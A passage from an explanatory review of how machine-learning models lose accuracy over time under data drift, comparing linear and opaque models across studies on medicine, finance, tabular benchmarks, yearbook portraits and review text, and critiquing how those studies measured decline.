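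The British comparison gave every model the same predictors, which experts had helped to choose for an existing logistic score. This made the comparison of model types fairer, but it excluded one of the main risks of opaque models in practice, since they often use hundreds of features, any of which may change. The German models used laboratory results, medications and clinical notes, so changes in the data could affect them in many more ways. None of these comparisons included an additive model, so they do not show whether a readable model that can learn curves would combine the strengths of both types.

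Tuning also matters. Dong and colleagues chose settings by cross-validation on data from 2012 to 2016, which, as Friedman warned, favours models that fit the old population closely. More heavily regularised versions might have performed slightly worse at first and declined more slowly, as the L2-penalised regression did relative to other regressions in the veterans' data.

In these studies, a model's initial performance is easier to measure than its rate of decline. In British heart surgery, the AUC over the whole test period was 0.834 for XGBoost, 0.835 for the random forest and 0.819 for logistic regression, and the two tree-based models still had higher combined scores at the end. Results on the rate of decline are mixed. Opaque models kept their calibration better in the veterans' hospitals, logistic regression did so at one British hospital, and the national British data don't show whether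 logistic regression or the random forest declined faster.

A simple calculation shows how uncertain the rates are. If a complex model starts with a lead and loses performance faster, its lead lasts for

starting lead / difference in monthly decline

According to the British trend lines, XGBoost led logistic regression by 0.013 at the start and declined faster by 0.000024 a month. At that rate, its lead would last about 45 years. But between the first three months of 2017 and the same months of 2019, its lead shrank from 0.0138 to 0.0055, and at that rate it would disappear after about another 16 months. Both estimates come from the same models and patients. Drift would be irrelevant to the choice of model under the first estimate and decisive under the second, though neither is a credible forecast.

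The choice also depends on how often a hospital updates its model. If it refits the model every year, only the decline within each year matters. On the British trend lines, XGBoost would lose 0.0003 more than logistic regression in a year, which is much less than its starting lead of 0.013. If the hospital never updates the model, the rate of decline matters more, but so does level drift. Level drift made every type of model overpredict in the veterans' hospitals, and a new intercept can correct it in any type of model.

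## Comparisons over time in finance, operations, security and text

Outside medicine, researchers have compared more kinds of model on many more datasets, including ones on loans, house sales, flights, deliveries and product reviews. Most of these comparisons measured the models' accuracy on later data, and fewer measured how much accuracy the models had lost since training. The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

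### Four types of model on 32 datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, compared ridge regression (linear regression with the L2 penalty described in the previous section), random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. The data covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers kept only combinations of model and dataset in which the model performed well at first, explaining roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

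For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained the model on the year before a random date, measured its mean squared error (MSE) on data from around that date, and measured it again on data from a later date. The result was the ratio

relative error = MSE at the later date / MSE at the time of training

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new.

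Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, or 116 or 117 of them. They do not specify how much the error had to grow, or for how long, for a combination to count as degraded. They also give no separate figures for the four types of model. Ridge regression, the only linear model, could have degraded in anywhere from about 63% to 100% of its combinations, depending on how many of those that held up used it. The overall figure therefore doesn't show whether ridge regression aged better than the other models.

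It is also not the probability that a deployed model will fail. Of the 32 datasets, 26 concern American airports or the stocks of large American companies. The same storms and holidays affect many airports, and the same market movements affect many stocks, so these datasets provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated datasets would.

The ratio also penalises models that start out accurate. Suppose two models predict the same outcome, which has a variance of 100. Over a year, the first model's MSE rises from 10 to 20 and the second's from 30 to 36. The first then has a relative error of 2 and the second only 1.2, even though the first is still much more accurate. In part of their analysis, Vela and colleagues count a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, so the first model would fail their test and the second would pass.

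Their most direct comparison between a linear and an opaque model uses the weather data. The neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression trained on the same records stayed accurate for several years. The difference is striking, but this is one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate a pattern. A linear model may also suit this task particularly well, because tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's.

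A linear model could also have an advantage with stock prices, because a random forest, like the tree in the earlier x² example, can't follow a trend beyond the range of its training data. If a stock that traded between $80 and $120 during the training year rises to $150, a linear model that mostly repeats the latest price can follow it. The forest would do better if its developer trained it to predict the daily change instead of the price.

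When the researchers refitted ridge regression to successive three-month windows of the waiting-time data, the contributions of patients' age and gender varied between positive, negative and near zero. They recommend dropping the features that behave most erratically. But in three months of data, a seasonal pattern can look like a lasting one, and the published plot of the contributions has no margins of error. As with the refitted clinical models, some of the changes could be due to sampling noise or to weight moving between correlated features.

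Seasonal changes in error can also make a model appear to age. If a model's MSE is 4 every winter and 2 every summer, its relative error six months after training is 2 if it was trained in summer and 0.5 if it was trained in winter. After a year, it is 1 in both cases. Vela and colleagues found similar yearly cycles in errors on flight delays and hospital waiting times, even though the models were usually predicting less than an hour ahead. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

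The researchers' results show that the same drift can severely degrade one model and barely affect another. They also conclude that ageing is a different phenomenon from drift, because some models deteriorated on data that seemed stable, but their evidence doesn't support this. A frozen model applies the same rule every day, so its expected error can change only if P(X,Y) changes. The researchers had checked that the outcomes contained no abrupt jumps, but the features, or their relation to the outcome, could still have changed gradually.

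### Why random test cases flatter some models

Developers often test a model on cases drawn at random from the same period as the training data. In fraud detection, this can make the test far too easy. Suppose a gang makes 50 fraudulent payments through one fake shop in June. A random split might put 35 of them in the training data and 15 in the test data, and a model that has memorised the shop's name will catch all 15. When the gang switches to another shop in July, the model will miss all of its payments.

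Whether a random split is appropriate depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two hypothetical people working with the same payment records. One looks for fraud among past payments, so her unchecked cases come from the same period as her training data, and a random split is a fair test. The other wants to block new payments as they arrive, so he should test his model only on payments made after those in its training data.

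Few public datasets allow the second kind of test. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to compare models on recorded features. After the researchers excluded datasets with other faults, 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to split them by time. The researchers assembled eight datasets with dates, four from public competitions and four from systems in commercial use. They then tested 18 methods on later records.

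The linear model had the worst average rank, 8.8, compared with 2.9 for XGBoost and 2.4 for the best method, an ensemble of neural networks. It did worse than XGBoost on all eight datasets. Its typical error was 21% larger than XGBoost's when forecasting temperature but only 1% larger when predicting how long a restaurant takes to cook an order. For loan default, its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.867 for XGBoost.

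The opaque models varied in accuracy, and some did worse than the linear model on particular tasks. A random forest made larger errors on house prices and grocery delivery times, and CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, was less accurate at predicting which customers would use a discount. Several neural networks also did worse than the linear model on house prices.

These linear models were not transparent either, since the datasets have a median of about 260 features and the loan data have 696. The comparison did not include a short scorecard, or an additive model with curves, which might have recovered some of the accuracy the linear model lost by using only straight lines.

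To see how the choice of test affects rankings, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits and three random ones, with the same numbers of cases in each. In most of the datasets, XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on later cases than on random ones. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may exploit information that leaks between cases from the same period, as the fraud model did with the fake shop. The experiment shows that a random split can exaggerate the lead of boosted trees. It compared only XGBoost and three neural networks, so it does not show whether a linear model would have closed the gap.

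Later cases can also be easier to predict. On the loan data, errors tended to fall over time even as the cases became less similar to the training data. Rubachev and colleagues explain that the outcome can become less noisy, so a model's score improves, although a model trained on recent loans would do better. An operator who saw the falling error rate might conclude that the model didn't need updating.

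### Which records to hold back

Developers have to make a second split before deployment. They fit the model to some of their records and use the rest, called the validation set, to choose settings such as the number of trees or when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues used the newest records for validation. This imitates the future, but it keeps the model from learning from the newest records, which are likely to resemble the cases it will meet in use.

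Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, reran the benchmark with different validation sets and tested the models on the same later cases. Choosing validation cases at random improved performance by 2.17% on average, measured by higher AUCs for yes-or-no outcomes and smaller errors for numerical ones. Training on the newest records and validating on older ones improved it by 2.18%.

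In a separate experiment with three neural networks, Cai and Ye measured where the gains came from. Accuracy improved by 1.62% when they removed the gap between the training records and deployment, and by 0.59% when they made the validation cases about as far from the training cases as the future cases would be. So most of the benefit came from training on newer data.

The choice of validation set also changed how far the linear model trailed XGBoost. The table shows the linear model's deficit on each task, calculated from Cai and Ye's results. For the first three tasks, the deficit is the difference in AUC. For the others, it is how much larger its typical error was than XGBoost's.

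| Task | Newest records held back | Older records held back |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| Use of a discount | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Purchase of home insurance | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| House prices | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Restaurant cooking time | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Grocery delivery time | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Driving time | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Temperature | 18.8% | 18.8% |

On discounts, the two models performed almost equally well until both could learn from the newest records, and then XGBoost did better. On driving times, the linear model closed nearly half of its gap with XGBoost. XGBoost did better in every comparison in the table, but a researcher who tried only one validation method could have reached quite different conclusions about how much worse the readable model performs.

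Data preparation can matter even more. Cai and Ye removed the special encodings of numerical features that the original benchmark had given some models. Without them, a plain neural network predicted loan default with an AUC of 0.473, which is worse than guessing, while the same type of network had reached 0.85 in the original benchmark. The linear model had an AUC of 0.817 without the encodings. Cai and Ye attribute the network's low score to defaults being rare, which makes the task hard for networks that can't extract useful patterns from raw numbers.

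They also claim that their method is more stable than random validation. Compared with the original benchmark, their method increased the standard deviation of the results by 17%, and random validation increased it by 154%. But they calculated the figure for random validation from three different random splits and the figure for their method from a single split, so part of the difference comes from the design of the comparison.

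*Beyond IID* reports that, on datasets with a time or group structure, validation sets that respected the structure gave better results on average than random ones, although the models' ranking stayed the same. This is compatible with the success of random validation elsewhere, because developers in this benchmark divide the training period into eight parts, hold back each part in turn and average the resulting models. The final prediction therefore always draws on the newest records, which removes the gap before deployment and, with it, the main advantage of random validation.

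Cai and Ye also found that neural networks lost information about seasons and trends. On the insurance data, a plain network learned to distinguish weekdays from weekends but did not learn the yearly cycle. They then encoded the date as sine and cosine waves with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods, and added an optional trend term. This improved the plain network's accuracy by 1.31%, but two more elaborate networks gained only 0.01% and 0.30%. Supplying the date as a single number made all three slightly worse.

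The same waves would work in a linear regression and stay readable, because the two coefficients for the yearly cycle determine its size and timing. A trend term is riskier in any frozen model. If house prices rose by 5% a year in the training data, the model will keep adding 5% a year even after prices start to fall.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained, so it doesn't need new parameters for each task. It takes labelled records as part of its input and uses them to predict the outcomes of new cases. An operator could therefore respond to drift by replacing old records with recent ones, without retraining the network. The recent records still need known outcomes, so the operator has to wait as long for them as with any other model.

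*Beyond IID* compared three foundation models with eight others, including linear and logistic regression, on 142 datasets. The researchers tested on later cases when an application required predictions about the future. The foundation models did best on small datasets and on those where a random split was appropriate, but they trailed tuned conventional models on datasets split by time.

Dataset size seems to explain most of that gap. Of the datasets split by time, 57% had more than 100,000 training records, compared with 8% of the rest, and foundation models performed poorly on large datasets of every kind. In an analysis that controlled for size and other properties, the time structure no longer had a significant effect on the best foundation model's rank.

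That is weak evidence that foundation models cope well with drift. Judging from the published percentages, only nine or ten of the datasets split by time had 100,000 records or fewer, which is too few datasets to rule out a moderate effect. The study also measured accuracy on later cases but not how quickly it declined. Several of the researchers disclose that they develop foundation models.

Helli and colleagues (2024) also built a foundation model specifically for drift, Drift-Resilient TabPFN. According to Cai and Ye, it uses a second-order model to capture how learned causal relationships shift over time. Cai and Ye left it out of their comparison because it depends on one kind of architecture and tends to need a lot of computing power.

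### Accuracy lost and accuracy left

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) measured how accurate models were on later data and how much accuracy they lost. They trained models on all the data up to a given date, tested them on held-out cases from the last period before that date, then tested them on every later period. They repeated this for each possible date and averaged the results. The task with the longest history was to classify pupils as male or female from 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013.

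The table shows five of the 21 models. A convolutional network detects small patterns anywhere in an image, while a plain network treats the pixels as separate numbers. A pretrained encoder is a network already trained on a large collection of other images. The researchers left its parameters unchanged and fitted only a linear classifier to its output. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing (assumed to be 50% accurate) disappeared.

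| Model | Accuracy in last training period | Accuracy in later periods | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large plain network | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt encoder | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Small plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3 encoder | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The small plain network lost the fewest points of all 21 models, and the large convolutional network was among the models that lost the most. Anyone choosing by points lost would therefore pick the small network, even though it got only 62.3% of later portraits right, compared with 79.0% for the large one.

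Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate initially are the first to lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Hand similarly argues that fine details are less likely to last than broad patterns. But the models' accuracy on the most distant years approached the 50% expected from guessing, and if every model ends up near that level, the one that started highest has to lose the most points. The large convolutional network lost a slightly smaller share of its advantage over guessing than the small plain one did.

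They support their explanation with maps of which parts of a portrait most affected each model's output. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network began to focus on the eyes, while the plain network still used the whole image, including the background. The maps show which features the networks relied on, but not which of them stopped being predictive. The researchers could have tested this by covering the eyes and measuring how much accuracy each network lost in each decade. They acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and that the size of the models also affected the results.

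They also conclude that pretrained encoders decline more gradually than networks trained on the portraits. The encoders do lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on average, but the result depends on the training cutoff date. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the encoders lost an average of 21.4 points and the convolutional networks 16.7. The encoders were also less accurate on later portraits, at 67.2% compared with 80.3% for the convolutional networks.

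The averages behind the table also need some caution. A model trained up to 1910 can be tested on about a century of later portraits, while one trained up to 2010 can be tested on only a few years. Models from the first half of the period therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the later tests but only half of the initial scores. These models also had the least training data, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the weakness of early models. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of suicide attempts by comparing old and new models on the same year's patients.

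Models trained up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. The convolutional networks gained 5.3 points and the encoders 4.4, presumably because the later portraits were easier to classify. As with the loan data, a change in difficulty can hide drift.

### Reviews and scientific abstracts

For text, Holzinger and Colletti used 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The models predicted each review's rating, from one to five stars. The simplest network averaged numerical representations of the words and ignored their order. Recurrent networks read the words in sequence, and transformers compared all the words with one another. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged so that every star rating counts equally. The last column is for models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014.

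| Model | Error in last training period | Error in later periods | Increase | Later error, first half of 2014 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| Word-averaging network, medium size | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| DeBERTa encoder | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

The DeBERTa encoder's error grew the least, but the transformer and the recurrent network still made better predictions in later periods. The last column shows that, with only half a year of training data, the recurrent network was more accurate than the word-averaging network at first (errors of 0.79 and 0.89) but less accurate on later reviews. For models trained on reviews up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent network was more accurate in both periods. A complex model's initial lead may therefore not last if it was trained on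 a short stretch of data, and that is when a developer would have the most reason to choose a simpler model.

In the third task, the models used titles and abstracts to assign scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 to seven subject areas. Nearly all performed equally well, starting with AUCs of 97% to 98% and later losing about three points. The two exceptions were pretrained encoders. One was DeBERTa, which had been the most stable model on the reviews but lost 6.5 points here. Stability on one task therefore seems to be a poor guide to stability on another.

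The text results also underestimate drift. All the text models started from encoders that other researchers had pretrained on large collections of text, mostly in 2018 or later. A classifier trained on abstracts up to 2005 could therefore use an encoder pretrained on text with the vocabulary of later years, which nobody could have had in 2005. Holzinger and Colletti mention this as a reason why the papers caused so little trouble.

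None of these image or text models is transparent, not even the simplest. The small plain network for portraits has about 98,000 parameters. The linear classifier on top of the DINOv3 encoder has only 770, but each one is a weight on a quantity computed by the encoder, with no obvious meaning. For the reviews, a linear model with one weight per word would have been a readable baseline. Its developer could have seen which words stopped predicting a good rating, and whether the model's original accuracy had depended on them.
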